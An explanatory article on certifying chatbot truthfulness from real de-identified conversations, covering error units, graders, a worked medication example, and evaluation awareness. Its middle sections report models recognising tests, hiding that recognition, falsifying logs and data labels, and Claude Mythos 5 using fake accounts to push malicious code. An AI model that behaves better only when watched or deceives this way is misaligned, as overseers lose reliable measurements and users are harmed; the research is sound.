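# Auditing AI truthfulness on real, de-identified user conversations

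## Staged tests, real usage and what a truthfulness certificate would claim

A truthfulness audit measures how often an AI chatbot makes false claims. An auditor collects some of the chatbot's answers, checks the claims in them and calculates a rate. The answers can come from a staged test, in which the model responds to prompts written or selected for testing, or from production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed model. Audits of production traffic usually use de-identified conversations, from which the developer has removed account links and identifying details such as names. This makes a reader less likely to recognise the user, but recognition is still possible because people tell chatbots a good deal about themselves in passing.

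Some people who care about the result cannot check it themselves. A certifier, a body independent of the developer that vouches for a stated claim about a model, could help them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of certification but noted that if automated testers behave differently from people, a system could be truthful during certification and lie to its real users. Researchers now use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it.

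A little algebra shows what such recognition could do to a certificate. Suppose a model takes a share *p* of its inputs for tests. Its claims are false at rate *e*<sub>T</sub> on those inputs and at rate *e*<sub>U</sub> on the rest. If answers are of similar length, the auditor measures

*p* · *e*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *p*) · *e*<sub>U</sub>.

The value of *p* may be close to 1 on staged tests and close to 0 in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts, labelled at least 98.9% of staged ones and about 5% of real ones as tests. So a staged test mostly measures *e*<sub>T</sub>, while the error rate users encounter is mostly *e*<sub>U</sub>. If *e*<sub>T</sub> is 0.5% and *e*<sub>U</sub> is 3%, the certificate would state about a sixth of the real error rate. Running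 more staged tests would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate.

That bad case may not be typical. A model that can sort transcripts on request may not notice a test unprompted, and a model that notices may not act on it, a distinction that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) draws. The studies that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews disagree on how much models' stated awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. But a certifier cannot assume that the two rates are equal, and developers do not always provide what is needed to compare them. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, such awareness changed the behaviour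 of its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

Even if no model could recognise staged tests, most of them would still not yield a prevalence, meaning the share of claims, answers or conversations in a defined body of traffic that have a given fault. Test writers pick hard or provocative prompts because easy ones teach them little. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for GPT-5.2, shows how much rates from staged tests and real traffic can differ. OpenAI measured deception in production traffic with automated graders, which are usually other language models that label answers. The graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that it writes before its answer and that outsiders usually cannot see, and flagged 1.6% of the traffic. In a staged test that asked the same model about charts after the images were removed, with strict rules on the form of the answer,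 the rate was 88.8%.

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the production rate fell from 7.7%, while the missing-image rate rose from 34.3%. OpenAI attributed part of the high missing-image rate to prompts that demanded, for example, a bare integer, which the model supplied instead of declining to answer.

Staged tests are still much better for finding rare disasters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its traffic-based method can measure at about one message in 200,000. But a certifier who wants to know how often ordinary users hear something false needs data from ordinary use.

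### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness concerns whether what a model asserts is true. Honesty concerns whether what it asserts matches what it believes or did, so far as anyone can know that. Evans and colleagues write the strict versions as two conditionals over every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

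A chatbot can be honest or truthful without being both. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe together because it learned this from an old leaflet, but later research has shown that they are not. The chatbot is honest but untruthful. Now suppose another chatbot concludes in its reasoning that two medicines are dangerous together, but tells an anxious user that they are safe because the user clearly wants to hear it. If the medicines happen to be safe, its answer is true, but the chatbot is still being dishonest. OpenAI's measure of deception in GPT-5.2 mostly concerns honesty, since the company's definition covers answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The 1.6% figure therefore cannot be used as a rate of false claims.

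Evans and colleagues prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, and their reasons are good ones for a certifier. A checker can compare a claim with the facts without settling what, if anything, a language model believes. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole. If training rewards a model for stating a falsehood and punishes it for dishonesty, the model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

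Truthfulness in this narrow sense leaves out a lot that a patient would care about. An answer can contain no false statements and still omit the one warning that mattered. A model can also keep its error rate down by saying very little, and Evans and colleagues concede that a system which asserts nothing passes trivially. But sometimes a model is right to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many false answers. The newer model would therefore do better on a certificate about false claims, which seems right, but the certifier should publish the abstention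 rate beside it.

### Hidden from whom?

A covert audit is an assessment that the audited model cannot tell apart from ordinary use. Whether users or the developer know about the audit is a separate question.

Hiding the audit from the model protects the measurement from evaluation awareness. With stored conversations this takes almost no extra effort, since the model was answering a real user. Replay, in which the auditor takes a past conversation up to a user's message and has another model write the next answer, hides the audit almost as well.

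Not telling users that someone will assess their conversations might make the sample slightly more representative, because people who expect a reader may ask different questions. But this secrecy raises consent and privacy law problems, and it isn't needed to hide the audit from the model.

A developer that knew in advance which conversations the auditor would sample could send those questions to a stronger model or allow more computing time for them. This risk matters for a certificate in a way that it does not for internal research. Evans and colleagues worried about a similar trick, in which a developer shows the certifier one system and deploys another.

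Published work so far is covert mainly in the first sense. OpenAI's replay study is the clearest case, because the test was hidden only from the model. OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the analysis itself, so the developer was fully informed. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data for model improvement. For notice to those users, OpenAI relied on its privacy policy, which gives general notice at most.

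### One per cent of health claims

Suppose a developer asks a certifier to confirm that fewer than 1% of the factual claims its chatbot makes in answers to consumer health questions are false.

Published figures come close to supporting this claim but fall short. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing on, had an error rate below 1% in five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These did not include health, for which OpenAI used HealthBench, a staged test of 5,000 conversations in which graders score answers against a rubric written for each example. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63%, which does not mean that 37% of its claims were false. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again used HealthBench tests for health questions.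 It measured factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing them, and warned against reading the results as production rates.

The developer's sentence also leaves five things open, and the certifier has to settle them before anyone samples a conversation.

A certificate would have to specify which traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the model, coding sessions, and any conversation with a file attached. Some of these exclusions could affect the results for health questions, because people may choose a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom, and a patient with a blood-test report may attach it. A certifier who samples the remaining conversations can make claims only about those. Somebody must also decide what counts as a consumer health question, including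 whether a question about running shoes and sore knees does.

The unit matters even more, because a 1% error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per answer. If a chatbot makes eight claims per answer and 1% of its claims are false, the share of answers containing an error can range from 1%, when every claim in an affected answer is false, to 8%, when no two errors share an answer. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 7.7%, and the chance of at least one error in a conversation of five such answers is about 33%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the first GPT-5 models, reports both rates. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of answers had at least one major error, with about seven correct claims per answer. For the older GPT-4o, the rates were 12.9% and 20.6%. The choice of unit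 can therefore change how large the gap between two models looks.

A chatbot can also lower its error rate per claim by padding its answers. If it makes eight claims per answer and 2% of them are false, adding eight truisms about sleep and drinking water to every answer halves the rate. Evans and colleagues foresaw this and suggested combining several measures. For health answers, publishing error rates per claim and per answer together would make the padding easy to spot.

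A plain count of false claims ignores severity, so a wrong approval date for a drug counts the same as a tenfold error in its dose. A certifier could count only "major" errors, the term in OpenAI's chart, provided that it defines "major" in advance. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and giving it a penalty of (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup>. With *a* = 1, ten claims at 0.9 carry the same total penalty as one claim at 0. With *a* = 2, they carry a tenth of it. Evans and colleagues would also count only "negligent falsehoods", which exclude errors that a contemporary system could not feasibly have avoided. A certifier might accept that exclusion when a system misses a recall announced an hour earlier, but the patient is still misinformed, so the plain count should be reported too.

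A certificate has to state the period its rate covers, because rates change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of the faults they tracked typically varied more within the life of one deployed model than they changed from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating the model's standing instructions during those months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The cause hardly matters to a certifier, because either way a rate measured in March may not describe June.

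Finally, error rates depend on the model version. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists six models under that one product name. Two of them appear in its chart of factual errors, where gpt-5-main got 9.6% of claims wrong, over twice the rate of gpt-5-thinking. Scores also depend on the evaluation settings. OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

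Once the certifier has settled all this, the claim might read: "This certificate covers the answers that version X, with web search on, gave in October to consumer health questions typed without attachments by users who permit such analysis. Fewer than 1% of the factual claims in those answers were false, and fewer than one answer in 1,000 contained an error likely to cause injury." This claim is too heavily qualified to make a good advertisement, but it is specific enough that someone could find it to be wrong.

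To test it, the certifier needs many conversations. Evans and colleagues point out that a fault on one input in 1,000 takes thousands of inputs to measure, too many for people to judge unaided. So the certifier also needs a way to judge claims at scale, and known correct verdicts (ground truth) for scoring the graders. It needs a lawful basis for reading people's health questions. Someone outside the company must also be able to check the work, which is hard at present. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that user conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them, so the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it.

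## Experiments on whether models recognise tests

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a staged test is to ask it. Researchers show the model a finished transcript in a fresh context, so that it reads the conversation as an outsider, and ask it to choose between "test" and "real use". This measures only whether the model can tell the two apart when asked.

Researchers search a model's chain of thought for statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" to see whether it raises the possibility of a test unprompted. OpenAI's o3 model occasionally produced this statement, in which alignment means behaving as the developer intends. The search misses reasoning that never mentions a test, such as reasoning about whether hidden checks will run on the model's code. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses the wider term "metagaming"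 for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story, whether or not the model guesses correctly. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes a player who picks a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one example, a version of o3 still in training had instructions not to use code for intermediate steps. It decided to comply because it reasoned that someone would see the code in the record.

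Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2 in June 2026. They compared about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations with tests for scheming (deceiving or sabotaging in pursuit of a goal), tests for reward hacking (satisfying the grader without doing the task) and four ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and research skill.

| Source of transcripts | Detector answers "test" | Model states that it is in a test | Metagaming |
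|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replayed conversations gave rates close to the real ones on all three measures.

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real traffic support this, since they came largely from users who were trying out what the model could do or who wanted help with school assignments. So the 98.9% mainly shows that these tests look nothing like ordinary conversations. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would spot a test question written as a worried message about a rash. But a truthfulness auditor still has reason to be uneasy, because short factual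 questions with one checkable answer are convenient to grade and also look a lot like homework.

The 26.8% depends heavily on one dataset, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half of the scheming transcripts. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in a test 43.7% of the time in that dataset, but less than 5% of the time in most of the others.

Needham and colleagues found a weaker version of the same ability a year earlier, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. On plain chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, below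 the 0.81 of two human reviewers. The models, including newer ones, also answered "test" too often. Since the two studies used different transcripts, the rise to nearly 100% in the later study may be due as much to easily recognised tests as to better models.

Still, newer models seem to mention more often that they might be being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra stated this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, according to OpenAI's system card. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version showed still more signs of awareness.

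Models can learn to recognise tests without being trained to do so. During a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training, its stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests. A model that learns to work out what a task rewards may also learn to recognise tests.

### What silence leaves open

The GPT-5.2 data give little support for treating a chain of thought that never mentions a test as evidence that the model took the situation for real. In eight of the 15 scheming datasets that Williams and colleagues used, the model never stated that it was in a test. Yet the detector, which was also GPT-5.2, labelled more than 99% of the transcripts in each of those eight as tests. The model was therefore able to recognise these tests, but the transcripts cannot show whether it did so silently while taking them.

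Models can become better at recognising tests while disclosing that recognition less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who tracked only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that recognition was falling.

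The results for o3 are similarly ambiguous. One scenario tested whether the model would falsify a log after recording values above a permitted threshold. Between a late stage of capabilities training and release, metagaming in that scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

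Developers with access to a model's internals can examine more than its text. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal sense of being in a test was connected to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Kumari reports, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. An outside certifier would usually have the text at most. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that several of the properties that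 let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test is different from behaving better in it. The obvious check, comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, can badly mislead.

Suppose a model goes through two scenarios 100 times each. It mentions a test in 40 runs of the first scenario, where it deceives 2% of the time, and in five runs of the second, where it deceives 20% of the time. Within each scenario, mentioning a test makes no difference to the deception rate. When the scenarios are pooled, the runs that mention a test have an expected deception rate of (40 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.20) / 45, or 4%, and the others have a rate of (60 × 0.02 + 95 × 0.20) / 155, or 13%. Awareness appears to cut deception by about two-thirds because the model mentions a test more often in the scenario where it deceives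 less.

GPT-5 said it was being tested in 14% of samples, and overall it took less covert action when it did so. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* attributes this pattern to differences between environments. Apollo Research found no consistent link within individual environments, and it withdrew its earlier interpretation of the correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 was deceiving less because it recognised the tests.

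Experiments that directly raise or lower a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness made models act covertly more often and injecting it made them do so less often. This effect makes some safety results harder to interpret. When OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They warned that the trained model might also have become better at noticing tests, in which case some of the improvement would disappear in ordinary use.

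Anthropic has used activation steering, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept and then weaken or strengthen it while the model runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed patterns that had grown stronger over Sonnet 4.5's training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". The model then said significantly less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results.

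In that experiment, a model with its suspicion turned down may behave worse because it trusts a dubious email, which would also happen in real use. The work on Claude Opus 4.6 had a better control. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes the system card, which reports that inhibiting one pattern, labelled "Testing vs. Conversation" by Anthropic, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced stated awareness of being tested. Inhibiting random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the change was not just the result of disturbing the model. With the pattern inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than an untouched Claude Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. This is decent evidence that recognising the test improved the model's score. However, inhibiting the other awareness patterns that Anthropic tried also had much smaller effects, so the result depends a good deal on which pattern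 actually represents awareness.

In the largest comparison with real use, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), all six OpenAI models studied behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable production situations. This runs against the common worry, which the earlier findings fit, that models behave better when they are tested. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings that it meets during a long task, and the real cases came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The rate of stated awareness of being tested was 57.0% to 83.7% in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

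The explanation seems to lie in what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material a model reads). A model that suspects a genuine warning was planted may ignore it and think it has passed.

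Those percentages are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an intervention. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation produced no significant change, while naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed success substantially, in opposite directions. The size of the gap between test and real cases may not carry over to other settings, because the cases were only approximately matched and the sample was just six models from one company. The intervention doesn't depend on that matching and is the more useful result for anyone designing an audit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so the test could still rank models even though its rates were wrong.

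A model can also treat its belief that it is in a test as permission to act harmfully. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model's written claim that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of why it acted as it did. Newer models behaved better in the scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

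### Honesty and factual errors

Several of these experiments bear on honesty, since covert action includes misrepresenting or concealing information that a user would want. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo, which had three days for its tests, told OpenAI that Astra's awareness was so high that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

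None of these experiments counted ordinary factual mistakes, and results on deception may not apply to them. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give that dose whether or not it recognises a test. Recognising a test could still change how carefully the model checks a source, how much certainty it expresses and whether it answers at all. The purpose the model guesses for the test might matter as much here as it did for Hsu and Arnesen's agents. If the model takes a question for a quiz with no penalty for errors, it may guess, which would make the error rate in the test higher than the rate users encounter. If it suspects a test of hallucination, it may abstain, which would make the test's error rate too low.

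An auditor could measure this by writing each factual question twice, once in exam style and once as an ordinary message, and comparing the rates of false claims. If claims are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.5% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 430 claims in each version. Detecting a difference between 0.8% and 1.2% requires about 9,700. Even with this smaller difference, a model could meet a 1% limit on exam-style questions but exceed it on ordinary messages.

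## Automated fact-checking of answers to real users

Detecting the smaller of those two differences requires checking about 19,400 claims across both versions. At ten minutes per claim, a person would need more than 3,200 hours. Auditors therefore give most of this work to an automated grader, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each one and returns a verdict.

Researchers used automated fact-checking on public test prompts before applying it to real conversations. In FActScore, a public test, models write biographies of notable people, and in LongFact they give detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts. Both tests score the separate claims in a long answer. OpenAI followed this approach when it tested GPT-5 in August 2025, and it published the grader's instructions for the public prompts in an appendix to the system card. OpenAI did not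 say whether the grader for its test on ChatGPT prompts used the same instructions, but they are still a good guide to what such a grader has to do.

### A health conversation, claim by claim

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 71-year-old father, who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, has a heavy cold and a headache. She asks which painkiller to buy, and the chatbot suggests paracetamol. That evening she writes that he has had two cold-and-flu sachets since lunch and asks whether he can take some tablets now. She adds that her neighbour says ibuprofen would be fine as well.

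The chatbot answers that such sachets usually contain paracetamol, so they count towards the adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, which leaves him room for two tablets tonight. It adds that neither the tablets nor ibuprofen will interact with his medicine, and that a hot drink is the nicest thing for a cold.

Most of this is right. The part about ibuprofen is wrong, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and the two together can damage the kidneys, especially in an older person who is dehydrated. The part about two tablets may also be wrong, but nobody can tell without knowing how strong the sachets were and what he took in the morning.

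An auditor first selects the answers that assert facts, leaving out poems, birthday messages and other answers with nothing to check. The classifier used for this needs to read the whole conversation, because it may not recognise "can he take some tablets now?" on its own as a question about a drug dose. Errors in the answers it drops are never counted, so if short follow-up questions tend to get worse answers than opening ones, dropping those answers will make the chatbot look better than it is.

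The grader then splits the answer into claims. OpenAI instructs it to list every relevant factual claim once. The error rate depends heavily on how finely the grader splits the answer. In OpenAI's instructions, a two-sentence sample answer about Barack Obama is split into six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. If the dates of his presidency were wrong, the answer would be 17% false counted by claim and 50% false counted by sentence.

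The father's answer should yield five claims. A careless grader may find only four if it counts the statement about both painkillers as one claim. It may also leave out the part about the two tablets, which the daughter is most likely to act on, because that part reads as advice and the instructions direct the grader to real-world facts such as news, people, places and events.

Each claim must also stand alone, with names in place of pronouns and vague references. Here "his medicine" means lisinopril, which the daughter named only in her first message. If the grader reads it as the paracetamol, the false claim becomes "ibuprofen does not interact with paracetamol", which is true for ordinary doses. To guard against bad rewriting, OpenAI's instructions tell the grader not to count an error when the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original answer. This doesn't catch false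 statements that rewriting has made true, so the rewriting mistakes that remain will tend to lower the measured error rate.

The grader then looks for evidence. OpenAI allowed it up to three web searches per claim and required links and excerpts with each verdict of true, false or unsure.

| Claim | Correct verdict | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-and-flu sachets usually contain paracetamol | True | The grader finds one brand without it and answers "false" |
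| The adult limit for paracetamol is 4 grams in 24 hours | True in Britain | The grader finds an American packet that advises 3 grams |
| The father can take two more tablets tonight | Unsure | The grader assumes a strength for the sachets |
| Paracetamol does not interact with lisinopril | True | The grader finds a warning about painkillers in general |
| Ibuprofen does not interact with lisinopril | False | The grader has the wrong medicine and answers "true" |

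Even if every verdict is correct, the error rate depends on how the auditor counts the claim marked "unsure". The rate is 20% if the auditor keeps that claim in the total but doesn't count it as an error, 25% if the auditor drops it, and 40% if the auditor counts it as false. The one rewriting mistake about "his medicine" lowers the rate under the first rule from 20% to zero.

Finally, the grader has to judge how severe an error is. This requires predicting what the person will do next, which the grader can't check against a web page as it can a claim. One ibuprofen tablet would probably do the father no harm, but a week of them might put him in hospital, and the conversation doesn't show how many he will take.

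### The GPT-5 production test

For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default. Since the new models had not yet launched, the graded answers were presumably fresh ones, written for the test. A grader with web access then looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI's chart gives these results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
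|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower claim error rate and gave 78% fewer answers with a major error. It made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3, so it did not reduce errors by saying less.

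The table's claim rate includes minor errors, but its answer rate counts only answers with a major error. From the table, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per answer. If these were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. Either the wrong claims are concentrated in a few answers or most of them are minor. A certificate that used the answer rate would therefore depend heavily on how the grader separates major errors from minor ones, and OpenAI's account of the test doesn't define either term.

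The error rate on real prompts was also very different from the rates on public tests. On LongFact and FActScore, with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was at most 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On SimpleQA, without the web, it answered 40% of the questions wrong. A certifier who relied on LongFact and FActScore would have underestimated the error rate in ordinary use by a factor of at least four, and one who relied on SimpleQA would have overestimated it by at least as much. Some of that gap comes from web access, and some may come from differences between the graders.

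The reliability of the 4.5% figure depends on the grader. OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which it took as grounds for confidence.

That is plausible, since a grader that looks up every claim may well do better than a person tired from checking many of them. But the 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret. Suppose there were only two verdicts, and at least half of the disagreements were errors that only the grader reported. The grader must then have marked at least 12.5% of the sample false, nearly three times its rate for gpt-5-thinking. So either the sample contained more doubtful claims than gpt-5-thinking normally produces, or the people had a third verdict to choose from, and probably one of these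 is true. Either way, the 75% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary traffic. If only 4.5% of claims there are false, a grader that marked everything true would be right 95.5% of the time.

A certifier would need two other numbers so that it could correct the measured rate. These are how often the grader passes a false claim and how often it flags a true one. The certifier should also test the parts that OpenAI's comparison left out. People who judge only extracted claims cannot discover a claim that the grader failed to list, such as the advice about two tablets. Errors that both the grader and the people missed will also go unfound if someone inspects only the disagreements.

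### What OpenAI has published since

In December 2025 OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, this time to test GPT-5.2. It reported that the Thinking version did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. A model then sorted the prompts by topic, which produced the error rates below 1% in five domains.

Error rates from different OpenAI system cards aren't directly comparable. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a news article about the December card, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims and a major error in 7.3% of its answers. Four months earlier, OpenAI's figures for the model of that name were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, the claim rate had fallen by three-quarters while the answer rate had risen by half. Finer splitting of claims, different prompts or a stricter definition of "major"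 would explain this pattern more easily than a more accurate model, which would normally lower both rates. The model may also have changed somewhat, since OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. A certificate for an error rate "below 1%" therefore has to name the versions of both the grader and the chatbot.

The safety documents then omitted factuality for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, has no section on it. OpenAI ran two internal tests of that model, one on higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance and law. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus* relays OpenAI's headline result, a relative reduction in hallucinations of up to 26.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published three days after the GPT-5.3 card, also has no factuality test among its safety evaluations.

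In April 2026, OpenAI again reported factual errors in its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, but measured them only on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, presumably meaning 23% less likely to be wrong. GPT-5.5's answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. If errors are independent, about a quarter more claims would be enough to produce this result.

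In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) used three sets of hard prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that are heavy on facts
- conversations that users had flagged for factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, used the same three sets of prompts. Both documents warn that the error rates do not reflect how common errors are in production, because OpenAI chose prompts on which its models are most likely to hallucinate. Sol, the larger model in the August update, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna, the smaller model, had error rates over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

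These are real improvements, but a 60% reduction could lower a chatbot's rate from 2.5% to 1% or from 50% to 20%, and only the first would make the health certificate attainable.

By September, OpenAI was again using only user-flagged conversations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. It measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had reported. The second measure is a sensible test of whether OpenAI has fixed a known fault, but it doesn't show how many faults remain unreported.

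Hard prompts teach a developer more per graded answer, and OpenAI writes that it wants a sensitive research signal. But a user would want to know the factual error rate on representative ChatGPT prompts. The GPT-5.2 card is the latest of these documents to report that rate, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since.

A method for closing this gap already exists. In the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards, OpenAI estimated how often its models would produce disallowed content on representative, de-identified traffic. For GPT-5.5, it estimated potential harassment violations in about 0.056% of conversation turns, or one in 1,800, before any other safeguard. A company that can estimate a rate that low has most of the tools to estimate an error rate near one claim in 100, even if factual errors are harder to label than harassment.

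The effort setting used in testing also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's announcement that scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. A certificate should not use the best score at any setting, because most people never choose a setting. OpenAI's August update took a better approach by running safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, on the grounds that most usage happens there.

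### Claims that resist a verdict

A better grader would fix the mistake about "his medicine", but it could not settle the claim about two more tablets, which depends on information in the father's kitchen. Real conversations contain many such claims. A chatbot tells people that their ferritin result is low, that their lease lets them leave in March, or that their rash sounds like eczema. If the user pasted in the blood test, a grader can read it. If the user only described it, or if de-identification removed the detail that matters, the grader can't check the claim by searching the web.

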